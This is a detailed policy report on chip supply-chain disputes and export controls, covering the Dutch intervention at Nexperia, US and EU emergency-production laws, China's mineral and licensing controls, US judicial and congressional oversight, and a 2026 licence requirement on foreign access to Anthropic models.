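Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and the United Kingdom. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut, package and test the chips. The plant in Dongguan, China, handled about 70% of the company's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

On 4 October, four days after the order, the Chinese government required licences for exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Chips made from European wafers were therefore stuck in China. Later in the month, Nexperia's head office stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the local managers had not paid for them, and the Chinese unit announced that it would operate independently.

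Nexperia's chips are simple transistors, diodes and logic parts that help run headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes. The company sold over 100 billion a year for about $2 billion, or roughly two cents each. A car needs hundreds of them, and a manufacturer has to test a replacement chip before using it in a safety system. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico in late October and soon after estimated that the shortage would reduce its annual profit by ¥150 billion, about $1 billion.

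On 1 November, the US and Chinese governments announced an agreement to restart exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, as part of the trade truce that also suspended the affiliates rule. The Netherlands was not a party to the agreement. Chinese officials began granting exemptions. On 19 November, Karremans suspended his order, keeping only the requirement that Nexperia inform him when it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

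Karremans said he suspended the order because chips were leaving China again, Nexperia showed no sign of resuming the behaviour that had worried him, and the court's measures were still in place. He also said suspending it would help the talks with China. The Dutch government called the Chinese exemptions "a show of goodwill". According to the record of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, MP Laurens Dassen pointed out that Karremans had told *The Guardian* less than a week before suspending the order that he would do it all again. Dassen had requested a debate on the case.

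Karremans told parliament in December that the government was keeping the order in reserve because the court protects the company's interests, which may differ from the public's. The order's maximum term of one year would ordinarily have ended on 30 September 2026.

### One company becomes two

On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended. It cited a carelessly handled conflict of interest, broken agreements with the ministry and cuts to the powers of European managers. The investigation also covers the rift between the Chinese units and the rest of the company, which the Chamber found had severely disrupted production. Nexperia welcomed the ruling in its *Update on company developments* (2026). Wingtech expressed "profound disappointment" at not recovering its shareholder rights, according to Global Times' *Wingtech expresses strong dissatisfaction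 with Amsterdam Enterprise Chamber’s latest ruling* (2026).

Carmakers had largely found ways around the shortage by March, according to CMS's *Europe's chip crisis* (2026), but Nexperia remained split. Its accounts exclude five Chinese subsidiaries from 1 October 2025 because it no longer controls them. The split and related write-downs led to one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026).

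Each half of Nexperia has been replacing what the other used to supply. According to Digitimes' *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026), the Chinese unit said in August 2026 that it had established complete domestic supply chains for logic chips and a common type of power transistor, after 330 days without normal wafer supplies. The other half has expanded packaging in Malaysia and the Philippines, where it had installed capacity for about 55 billion chips a year by October. It also signed up India's Tata Electronics and the American manufacturer Polar Semiconductor as partners.

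Nexperia's revenue outside China reached $389 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). That was 9% more than in the previous quarter but about 25% below the whole company's average quarterly revenue in 2024.

Courts in China and the Netherlands are now handling opposing claims in the dispute. In August a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's stakes in the five Chinese subsidiaries, worth about €274 million, while Wingtech sued for CNY 8 billion (about €1 billion), according to Evertiq's *Chinese court freezes Nexperia assets worth €270 million* (2026). Nexperia is suing Wingtech, Nexperia China and Zhang in the Netherlands for damages it puts at $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

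On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two claims in China and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. The penalties are mostly €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total, according to Wingtech's account in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The Dutch courts can collect more easily from Wingtech's assets in Europe, the most valuable of which is probably Nexperia.

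The court also confirmed that its appointed officials may look for investors in Nexperia. Wingtech says the officials proposed that it keep the Chinese companies while outside investors take control of everything else, which it calls expropriation. The officials deny that they are preparing to sell a majority or divide the company, and say that Wingtech and the local managers have in effect already divided it. The officials argue that returning control to Wingtech would endanger the business because of export controls in several countries.

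In July, Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma had tried to settle the dispute in Beijing. NL Times' *Netherlands tried to settle Nexperia, ASML disputes on trade visit to China* (2026) reports that Sjoerdsma thought his Chinese counterpart also wanted to end it. The November rulings suggest that an agreement between ministers would not settle it without Wingtech.

### Did the intervention work?

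Karremans defends the order by arguing that Europe would otherwise have lost its last capacity to make this type of chip. Infineon, STMicroelectronics and others still make many older kinds of chip in Europe, so his claim can be true only of a narrow range of products. But the factories in Hamburg and Manchester are still running, and the court's findings about dismissals and reduced powers support his view that the danger was real.

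He also wanted to preserve mutual dependence. As long as China needed European wafers and Europe needed Chinese packaging, he reasoned, neither could safely cut off the other. That dependence has since weakened on both sides. The Chinese government had the stronger position in the short run, because a carmaker without finished chips stops production within weeks, while the packaging plant in Dongguan could look for other wafers.

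The government had foreseen that China would be sensitive about the order, and Karremans says officials had considered various scenarios. They told few people in advance because a leak could have led Zhang to move assets faster. This secrecy made it harder to prepare. Warning carmakers to build up stocks, for instance, would have reduced the damage from an export block but could also have revealed the plan.

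### What carries over to AI chips

A two-cent transistor and an H200 can both depend on packaging in another country. When TSMC's Arizona plant has to send its wafers to Taiwan for packaging, it depends on a foreign step just as Nexperia's Hamburg factory does.

A lost supplier would be much harder to replace for AI chips than for ordinary chips like Nexperia's. Nexperia had other packaging plants and could add capacity within a year, but nobody could replace TSMC's advanced packaging that quickly. A shortage of ordinary chips can also delay AI hardware directly, because every server needs power transistors and simple logic parts.

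No Chinese company controls Nvidia, TSMC, ASML or the main HBM makers, so their home governments have little reason to seize control of them. Smaller suppliers of materials, lasers or components are more exposed to intervention over ownership, and HieFo's purchase from Emcore is an example.

### Emergency orders in the United States and the European Union

The Dutch order restricted what a company could do with its factories. Other emergency laws let officials decide which customers a company serves first.

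| | Dutch Goods Availability Act | US Defense Production Act, Title I | EU Chips Act, crisis stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A minister finds an order necessary to keep goods available in preparation for emergencies | The president finds it necessary for national defence, including critical infrastructure | EU governments declare a crisis after serious shortages threaten essential products |
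| Order available | Freeze, alter or maintain goods | Fill certain orders first; allocate materials | Fill certain orders first |
| Compensation | State pays for damage from the order (1952 text) | Buyer pays for the goods | Buyer pays a fair and reasonable price |
| Use for chips | Nexperia, 2025 | Routine priority for defence contracts | Not activated in the 2025 Nexperia shortage |

BIS runs the main American priority system for industrial goods. Suppose the Pentagon needs 2,000 AI chips and the supplier has already sold its output for months ahead. The Pentagon can put a priority rating on its order, and the supplier must then fill that order before unrated ones. The supplier passes the rating on to its own American suppliers, who must also give the work priority. The Act protects companies from claims by customers whose deliveries slip as a result. A company that deliberately refuses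 a rated order risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison for those responsible.

The US system for prioritising defence orders works well for parts from Texas, but it can't compel TSMC in Taiwan or SK Hynix in South Korea to comply. The Pentagon has supply arrangements with South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and other partners, but not with Taiwan. Under these arrangements, the partners' companies can volunteer to give American defence orders priority.

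During the 2021 chip shortage, the Biden administration said it might use the Act to force companies to disclose their inventories and orders, but it relied on a voluntary request. In 2024 BIS used the Act's survey power to ask American companies where they bought older types of chips. Congress renews the priority power for limited periods, and the extension in force in early 2026 ran to 30 September 2026. The president's power to block foreign acquisitions comes from the same Act but is permanent.

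The EU Chips Act is harder to activate because the European Commission must propose the crisis stage and national governments must approve it. The Commission can then give priority orders only to factories that have a special status under the Act, or to companies that accepted this duty in return for public support. A company can object if it cannot fill the order or if doing so would be an unreasonable burden. If it refuses without such grounds, it can be fined up to 1.5% of its average daily turnover for each working day.

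The crisis stage would have helped little with Nexperia. Europe had the wafers, but the packaging was done in China, where the Commission's orders do not apply. The crisis stage would also help little in a shortage of AI chips, since no factory in the EU makes the logic dies for the leading models. The Dutch government cites a planned revision, Chips Act 2.0, as one way to prevent similar disruptions. The revision could improve monitoring and pay for packaging plants, but it could not give the Commission authority over factories abroad.

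### Commanding a company across borders

The Dutch government wrote its order to cover the whole Nexperia group. Karremans told parliament that such an order can protect production even outside the EU, because it works through the head office's control over its subsidiaries. The government also contacted Germany and the United Kingdom very early so they could help supervise compliance at the factories there.

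The Dutch intervention in Nexperia worked where local managers and the local government accepted the head office's authority, but in Dongguan neither did. The head office still legally owned the Chinese subsidiaries, but people in China controlled the premises, payroll and customer accounts, and a Chinese court backed Wingtech. The Dutch authorities could punish those who disobeyed only if those people or their assets came within Dutch jurisdiction.

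Governments can use emergency powers far more reliably to keep a factory at home than to keep a multinational supply chain running. Inspectors in Hamburg are enough to enforce an order not to move a machine out of the city, but an order to deliver finished chips needs the cooperation of every plant in the chain, including plants whose own governments may have ordered them to do the opposite.

A government can improve its chances of intervening successfully in a chip company by stockpiling the parts made abroad, or by securing a second plant in a friendly country, before it acts. Nexperia's extra capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines now provides that backup, but the company built much of it after the shortage began.

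## China's own controls and its responses to foreign ones

The Chinese government could block Nexperia's exports within four days of the Dutch order because it already had an export-licensing system, which resembles the American one in many details. It also has laws that punish companies for obeying foreign restrictions, and it controls which American chips Chinese companies may buy, often through unpublished instructions.

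### How a Chinese export licence works

The Export Control Law, which took effect in December 2020, requires exporters to get a licence for listed items. According to the text in China Justice Observer's *Export Control Law of China (2020)* (2020), they also need one for an unlisted item if they know, or officials tell them, that it could endanger national security. A notice from officials works much like an American is-informed letter. An applicant who is refused a licence can ask for an administrative review, but the result is final and can't be appealed in court.

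The Ministry of Commerce decides most applications under a regulation on dual-use items that took effect in December 2024. CSET's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, sets out the procedure. Suppose a Dutch equipment maker wants to buy dysprosium, a rare-earth metal used in magnets:

1. The Chinese exporter applies, supplying the contract, a technical description, and evidence of who will use the metal and for what.
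2. The Dutch buyer promises not to change the use or pass the metal on without the ministry's permission. The ministry can also ask for a certificate from the Dutch government.
3. The ministry has 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide. Time spent on expert opinions or site checks doesn't count, and no limit applies if the case has to go to the State Council, China's cabinet.
4. An ordinary licence covers one export to one user and lasts up to a year. Exporters with a good compliance system can apply for a general licence lasting up to three years.

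The ministry can put a buyer on a watchlist for not cooperating with checks, which means more paperwork and no time limit for a decision. Covington's *China Promulgates New Dual-Use Export Control Regulations* (2024) compares this to the US Unverified List. Exporters need special permission to deal with anyone on a stricter control list, which works more like the US Entity List.

The regulation also affects American licences. A company in China may not accept an export-control inspection by a foreign government unless the ministry consents, and a serious violation can bring a fine of up to 3 million yuan (about $440,000). A Chinese data centre that promises to admit BIS inspectors therefore needs the ministry's consent to keep that promise.

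### Penalties for obeying foreign restrictions

Chinese law gives officials several overlapping ways to act against companies that cut off Chinese customers.

| Measure | Who decides | Conduct it targets | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List (2020) | Ministry of Commerce | Cutting off or discriminating against Chinese companies | Bans on trade and investment |
| Blocking rules (2021) | Ministry of Commerce | Obeying foreign laws that reach too far into Chinese business | Orders not to comply with the foreign law |
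| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) | State Council departments | Making or carrying out discriminatory measures against China | Visa bans, asset freezes, lawsuits |
| Supply-chain regulation (April 2026) | State Council departments | Interrupting normal dealings or harming Chinese supply chains | Bans on trade, limits on entry to China |
| Extraterritorial-jurisdiction regulation (April 2026) | Ministry of Justice and other departments | Carrying out or promoting foreign measures that China considers unlawful | Asset freezes, fines, trade bans |

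PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, is the best-known case. The ministry investigated it in September 2024 over alleged discrimination against products from Xinjiang and put it on the Unreliable Entity List in February 2025. In October 2025 the ministry added TechInsights to the list. TechInsights is the research firm that had found a TSMC die inside Huawei's AI accelerator. Chinese companies can also sue. Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* describes a Nanjing case in which a Chinese company recovered over 80 million yuan from a foreign company that had stopped payments because of another country's sanctions.

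The 2026 regulations could leave an equipment maker unable to comply with both Chinese and US rules. For example, a Japanese company might stop servicing a Chinese chip factory because US rules require it to. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) says the supply-chain regulation could be a basis for retaliation against companies that refuse sales to comply with foreign export controls. If the Ministry of Justice has also found the US rule unlawful, nobody may help carry it out. Chinese organisations, including foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries, can apply for a waiver, but the Japanese parent apparently can't. If it keeps servicing the factory, it risks US penalties.

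It is unclear how much harm a company must do before officials can act. Debevoise reads the regulation as allowing an investigation whenever a company discriminates against Chinese parties, whether or not it harms a supply chain. Zhong Lun's translation seems to require substantial harm or the threat of it, which would protect many small suppliers.

Chinese officials have so far used their older powers relatively rarely, according to Debevoise. They have a practical reason for restraint, since the foreign companies that obey American chip rules include the makers of the machines Chinese factories most need.

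The supply-chain regulation also has domestic provisions resembling Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act. Yicai Global's *China Rolls Out First Rules on Industrial, Supply Chain Security* reports that officials must list key areas, build reserves and raise research spending for integrated circuits and other fields. In an emergency the State Council can order companies to produce and deliver goods.

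### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

Alumina refineries dissolve bauxite, which contains traces of gallium, and those with the right equipment can recover the gallium from the solution. Other companies purify the metal and combine it with arsenic or nitrogen to make lasers and power chips. Germanium comes mainly from zinc-smelting residues and coal ash. Most of it goes into optical fibre, infrared lenses and solar cells, but a little goes into the logic dies of AI chips, because chipmakers grow silicon-germanium inside some transistors to make them faster.

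Rare earths matter more for the machines that make chips. Refiners separate the mined ore into individual elements and turn them into metal, and China does more than 90% of this refining, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The motors that position wafers in lithography scanners use powerful rare-earth magnets. Magnet makers add dysprosium or terbium so that magnets stay strong when hot. Yttrium oxide protects the inside of etching machines from plasma. Some rare earths also serve as sputtering targets, which a machine bombards to deposit a thin film on a wafer.

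In 2023 the Chinese government began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, and in 2024 it banned exports of both metals and antimony to the United States. Since April 2025 it has also required export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium.

Direct Chinese exports of gallium and germanium to the United States fell to zero once licensing began, according to Chinese customs data that Bradford and colleagues cite. But American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico jumped after China's ban, which strongly suggests that Chinese material was still arriving through other countries. Bradford and colleagues are therefore too favourable to China when they contrast its controls with the loopholes in American ones.

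The licensing requirement for rare-earth exports caused a sudden shortage. China exported about 1,200 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in May 2025, roughly three-quarters less than a year earlier. Exports recovered to about 3,200 tonnes in June and passed 6,000 in August. The ordinary licensing timetable could account for much of the fall, because an exporter that applied on the first day had no right to an answer until about the second week of June. That delay was still long enough to stop some foreign car production.

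Yttrium remained scarce for longer. By November 2025 yttrium oxide cost more than $100 per kilogram in Europe, up from less than $10 at the start of the year, while the price inside China had risen only slightly. A gap that large means the export controls caused the shortage, not a lack of yttrium.

### The rule on 0.1% rare-earth content

On 9 October 2025 the ministry extended its rare-earth controls to goods made abroad. Geopolitechs' *China's New Restriction on Rare Earths* shows how closely the new rule follows the American de minimis and foreign direct product rules. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a translation of the rule, lists three kinds of foreign sale that would need a Chinese licence:

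- magnets, sputtering targets and certain related parts in which listed Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1% of the value
- listed materials and goods that foreign companies make from Chinese rare earths with Chinese mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling technology
- listed materials and goods that came from China in the first place

The American threshold for content is usually 25%. Suppose a Japanese company sells ASML a $20,000 motor assembly whose magnets contain $60 worth of Chinese dysprosium. The dysprosium makes up 0.3% of the price, so the company would need a licence from Beijing to ship the motor to the Netherlands. Even $20 worth, or 0.1%, would trigger the rule. Neodymium, the main rare earth in most such magnets, doesn't count towards the total because it isn't on the rule's list.

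A complete scanner priced at $200 million would have to contain $200,000 worth of listed rare earths to reach 0.1%, which is unlikely. The rule would therefore affect the supply of parts more than the sale of finished machines. It is also unclear whether the rule would cover finished chips. In *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements*, the Asia Business Daily expected it to apply to semiconductors made in other countries, but the rule's list names magnets, targets and parts containing the magnets, not chips made with a yttrium target.

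The controls would still have affected chip factories. The ministry would have reviewed applications case by case if the goods were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 layers or more, or the equipment used to produce either. It would generally have refused applications for military users and for subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed company. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the ministry described this ownership test as a way to prevent evasion.

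The 0.1% test was due to start on 1 December 2025 but has never applied. On 7 November 2025 the ministry suspended six of its October announcements for a year, as CGTN's *Chinese commerce ministry suspends some export control measures announced on October 9* (2025) reports. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, the ministry extended it to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes this as part of a wider extension of the trade truce while the two governments negotiated a lasting deal.

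China has suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States on a separate timetable, now extended to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Throughout, China has kept its ban on exporting any dual-use item to American military users. It has also kept its April 2025 licensing requirement for seven rare earths, so a foreign buyer of dysprosium still needs the ministry's approval during the truce.

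### Control over purchases of American chips

The Chinese government can also discourage or block purchases of chips that the United States allows to be exported. In August 2025, weeks after the US government had agreed to license Nvidia's H20 again, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, especially for government work, and asked some of them why they hadn't chosen domestic chips. In September, the internet regulator reportedly told large companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China. In November, officials reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips and to remove any foreign ones already installed in projects less than 30% complete.

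Chinese officials have approved H200 imports case by case. James reports that companies must keep most of the chips they are licensed to buy outside the mainland. This may help explain why so many of the chips ended up in Hong Kong. A US licence for China can cover a delivery to Hong Kong, but Chinese customs does not yet treat those chips as having entered the mainland.

Judging by prices, Chinese companies wanted more H200s than officials let in. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a public procurement result from October 2026 priced two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. That is about $64,000 per card, more than twice the $25,000 to $30,000 that Nvidia was probably charging. An order for two cards is weak evidence of what Tencent would pay for thousands, but the same article says that the quoted price of an eight-chip server had roughly tripled in a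 year.

Pressure to buy domestic chips extends beyond AI. Bradford and colleagues report that China's industry ministry asked large carmakers to buy 20% to 25% of their chips from Chinese suppliers. In 2023, regulators barred Micron's memory chips from critical infrastructure, citing cybersecurity. Bradford and colleagues also warn that the government may be slow to learn when such policies fail, because companies are reluctant to criticise them in public.

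### Bargaining, protection or security

The Chinese government explains its mineral controls as security policy. In a statement carried by SMM, a Chinese metals-information service, the ministry said that rare earths have military uses and that controlling them is common international practice. Both points are true, and the continuing ban on sales to American military users fits them. But security can't explain the whole policy, because the ministry suspended its ban on gallium sales to American civilian buyers in November 2025 even though the danger of those sales had not disappeared.

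Bargaining explains the timing better. The ministry announced the 0.1% rule ten days after BIS issued its affiliates rule, and both are now suspended until the same date. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) links the later extension for gallium to an effort to avoid escalation after a summit between Trump and Xi. But the 0.1% rule's legal basis was already in the 2024 regulation, so officials had prepared the power a year before they used it.

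Some details of China's controls also favour Chinese manufacturers. Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls* notes that electronic products containing processed magnet materials don't need a licence under the April 2025 rules. A company can therefore export a finished component from China without a licence, while a competitor in Japan has to wait for one to buy the magnet.

Protecting domestic industry is a stronger explanation for the limits on chip purchases. Each H200 that stays in Hong Kong leaves a potential order for Huawei or another Chinese chipmaker. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes the stockpile to reluctance to rely more on American technology. This reluctance is also partly a security concern, since the US government stopped H20 sales overnight in April 2025 and could do the same with the H200. The possible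 "backdoors" that officials also cite are unlikely to be their main worry, because they let ByteDance and Tencent import thousands of the chips.

The refusal could also be a tactic to obtain better chips, such as the B200, but it left Chinese AI companies without computing power they were ready to buy.

### Retaliation and restraint

Since 2023 Chinese mineral controls have repeatedly followed foreign measures within days.

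| Foreign measure | Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2023: the Netherlands announces licensing for some DUV scanners | 3 July 2023: licensing for gallium and germanium |
| 2 December 2024: new US controls on HBM and chipmaking equipment | 3 December 2024: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States |
| 2 April 2025: US "reciprocal" tariffs | 4 April 2025: licensing for seven rare earths |
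| 29 September 2025: US affiliates rule | 9 October 2025: the 0.1% rule |

Bradford and colleagues, writing before the last two exchanges, expected "continuing détente". They argue that domestic pressures hold both governments back. In the United States, chip companies lobby to keep their Chinese customers, and many politicians distrust heavy state intervention. The Chinese leadership depends on economic growth for much of its legitimacy, and growth in AI and electric cars needs foreign chips. It has therefore chosen retaliation that does China little harm. For example, it opened an antitrust case against Nvidia when the company could sell few advanced chips in China anyway, and it banned gallium exports to the United States after they had stopped.

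Events have partly supported this forecast. The April 2025 licensing requirements and the 0.1% rule went well beyond symbolic retaliation, so the domestic constraints were weaker than the article suggests. But both governments retreated from the October confrontation within about a month, probably in part because American manufacturers had learned from the shortage earlier that year how quickly they would run out of magnets. The retreat therefore reflected mutual deterrence as much as domestic restraint.

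Resistance within the US to new chip controls may also be weakening. If the Chinese government keeps Nvidia's chips out, Nvidia has less revenue in China to lose from new US controls. China's leverage from minerals could shrink too, because each shortage encourages other countries to build their own refineries and magnet plants. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in the American rare-earth producer MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years.

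Export-control laws in China and the United States do little to restrain either government. Officials can impose a restriction in a day and suspend it just as fast, which makes escalation easy and a truce possible. The 2027 US defence bill would reduce this flexibility on the American side by writing some controls into statute. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Chinese embassy objected in July to the three chip measures then due to go into the bill. China's Export Control Law allows countermeasures against any country that abuses export controls, so Beijing would not need a new law to respond. If Congress makes the equipment controls mandatory, US negotiators will have fewer restrictions they can offer to suspend in exchange for another extension in January.

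## Legal limits and legislative oversight of export controls

US officials can impose or suspend an export control in a day partly because courts and Congress have little part in the decision. Congress itself created this arrangement by writing the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) in broad terms and keeping most challenges to it out of court. Since Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025, many members of Congress have tried to take back some power over these decisions.

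### Why courts rarely intervene

A company can usually challenge a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a court can set the decision aside if the agency ignored evidence or gave no sensible reason. ECRA exempts export-control decisions from this kind of review. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the statute, but that is much harder to prove than bad reasoning.

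The Chinese yarn maker Changji Esquel sued after the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put it on the Entity List in 2020 over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. It argued that the Export Control Reform Act did not let BIS list companies for human-rights reasons. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown that BIS was violating a clear and specific prohibition.

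The phone maker Xiaomi had more success in 2021 when it challenged its place on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, which rests on a different statute and is open to ordinary judicial review. The Pentagon's evidence included an award Xiaomi's founder had received from the Chinese government. A judge found the case against the company weak and suspended its designation. If BIS had restricted Xiaomi under export-control law, it would probably never have had to defend such evidence in court.

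ECRA contains few clear and specific prohibitions. It largely leaves officials to judge which exports could add significantly to another country's military potential. BIS could therefore decide in 2022 that the A100 was too dangerous to sell to China and in 2026, under the same statutory language, that the far more powerful H200 might not be.

A challenger also has to know about a decision and have time to contest it. Licences are confidential, and an is-informed letter goes to one company. The letters are also often short-lived. BIS reversed course on chip-design software and the H20 within about three months, whereas a federal lawsuit can easily take a year. Once officials have withdrawn an order, a court will often dismiss the case as moot.

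Outsiders also cannot easily make BIS act. S&P Global (2026) cites CSIS figures showing that, as of July 2026, BIS had added no one to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. The trade truce with China probably explains much of this, but nobody could have sued to make BIS list a company.

### Who could sue over the H200 payment

ECRA's ban on fees for licence applications is one of its few specific prohibitions, which makes the 25% payment unusually open to challenge. But a challenger needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court could remedy. Nvidia and AMD have the clearest injury because they pay the tariff, which would be $7,500 on a $30,000 chip. The Congressional Research Service points out that they may have no interest in suing, since the government could respond to a defeat by refusing the licences, which would block the sales.

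Other possible challengers have different problems. The chip sales harm an American AI developer that competes with Tencent, but cancelling the payment would only make the chips cheaper for Tencent. A small American data centre that owed the tariff would be injured by it and would have no export licence to lose. It could argue that Section 232 doesn't authorise the tariff, but it would be badly placed to challenge a fee on exports because it exports nothing.

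Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, arguing that ECRA forbids the government to demand payment in connection with a licence. They asked the court only for access to company records, not to cancel the arrangement. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect records to investigate possible wrongdoing by directors, and they often use what they find in a second lawsuit. A court hearing that second lawsuit might have to decide whether the payment was legal. Even if it ruled the payment illegal, it would most likely order the directors to compensate Nvidia, and the government could keep collecting the tariff.

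The Congressional Research Service concludes that if nobody with standing sues, Congress's response may determine in practice whether a president can make such arrangements.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the same statute to AI models. It sent the developer Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence before foreign nationals could use two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Commerce lifted the requirement on 30 June after negotiations, though S&P Global calls the reversal partial.

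BIS had used such letters for years to stop shipments of chips and equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. Commerce cited section 744.22 of the export regulations, which covers military-intelligence uses and users from a few countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter covered foreign nationals generally and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Users in countries outside the section's scope, such as Canada, therefore lost access too.

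Lawyers also disputed whether using a model remotely is an export. Under the regulations, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology. Fable's users send prompts and receive answers, but they never see the model's weights or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

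Commerce could have answered that access to a model may give away some of its technology, because a competitor can train its own model on a large number of the first model's replies, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner compiled software as a release, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a reply that helped someone build a controlled cyberweapon might itself be an export. But this would justify controls on certain replies more easily than a ban on all foreign use.

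The procedure was equally contested. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, because is-informed letters do not follow the same process as licences. Commerce had reportedly also relied on ECRA's provision for emerging technologies. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members, two from each party, had already asked the narrower question of whether Commerce had followed that provision's interagency and public-notice steps.

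Kessler's answer only partly addresses their question. Section 744.22 lets BIS act by letter, but it requires a link to military intelligence. The emerging-technology provision is broader in subject but requires more procedure. Commerce could reply that the provision allows interim controls before the full process is complete. No court has decided whether that is enough.

The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later, so a court had little chance to rule on it. At the July hearing, Kessler said AI companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. Officials can therefore use a power of doubtful legality as a threat if the company would rather negotiate than go to court. Nvidia is in much the same position over the H200 payment.

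### From the GAIN AI Act to the AI OVERWATCH Act

Members of Congress first tried to limit this discretion over chips with the GAIN AI Act of 2025, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of that year's defence bill, which passed 77 to 20, according to MeriTalk. Negotiators dropped it from the final bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, Khawam reports. The January 2026 licensing rule kept part of the idea by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders.

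Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales. The bill would make BIS send Congress a copy of each application to sell AI chips to China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries at least 30 days before approving it. Congress could stop the sale in that time by passing a joint resolution, which needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Under the bill's text, a sale goes ahead unless Congress acts, although the Congressional Research Service describes the bill as requiring Congress to approve each licence.

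BIS would also have to certify for each sale, among other things, that there are enforceable ways to ensure the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support its country's military, intelligence or surveillance work. BIS would find it hard to certify this for Tencent or Alibaba while both are on the Pentagon's list. It would also have to certify that the sale will not reduce the American lead over the buyer's country in installed computing power. Read literally, this condition would rule out any large sale to China, because every chip that goes there narrows the lead. A strict official could treat the certifications as a ban, but a lenient one could sign them anyway, and it is hard to see who could challenge the signature in court.

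### Two classes of chip

The Foreign Affairs Committee approved a stronger version on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. This version still required notice to Congress for "covered" chips such as the H200 and added a class of "restricted" chips, for which BIS would have to refuse every licence. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, defines a chip as restricted if its total processing performance (TPP) is 21,000 or more, or if it has a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21.

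For any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026, the limits are much lower and match the thresholds in control-list entry 3A090. Congress would thus keep the H200 eligible for a licence but make a new chip with the same performance ineligible. The table applies the Senate thresholds to three existing chips and two hypothetical ones.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Result |
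|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Notice to Congress |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Notice to Congress |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 22 | 8,000 | Refusal |
| New chip matching the H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Refusal |
| New chip with the H20's computing power and the B200's memory | 2,368 | 2.9 | 8,000 | Notice to Congress |

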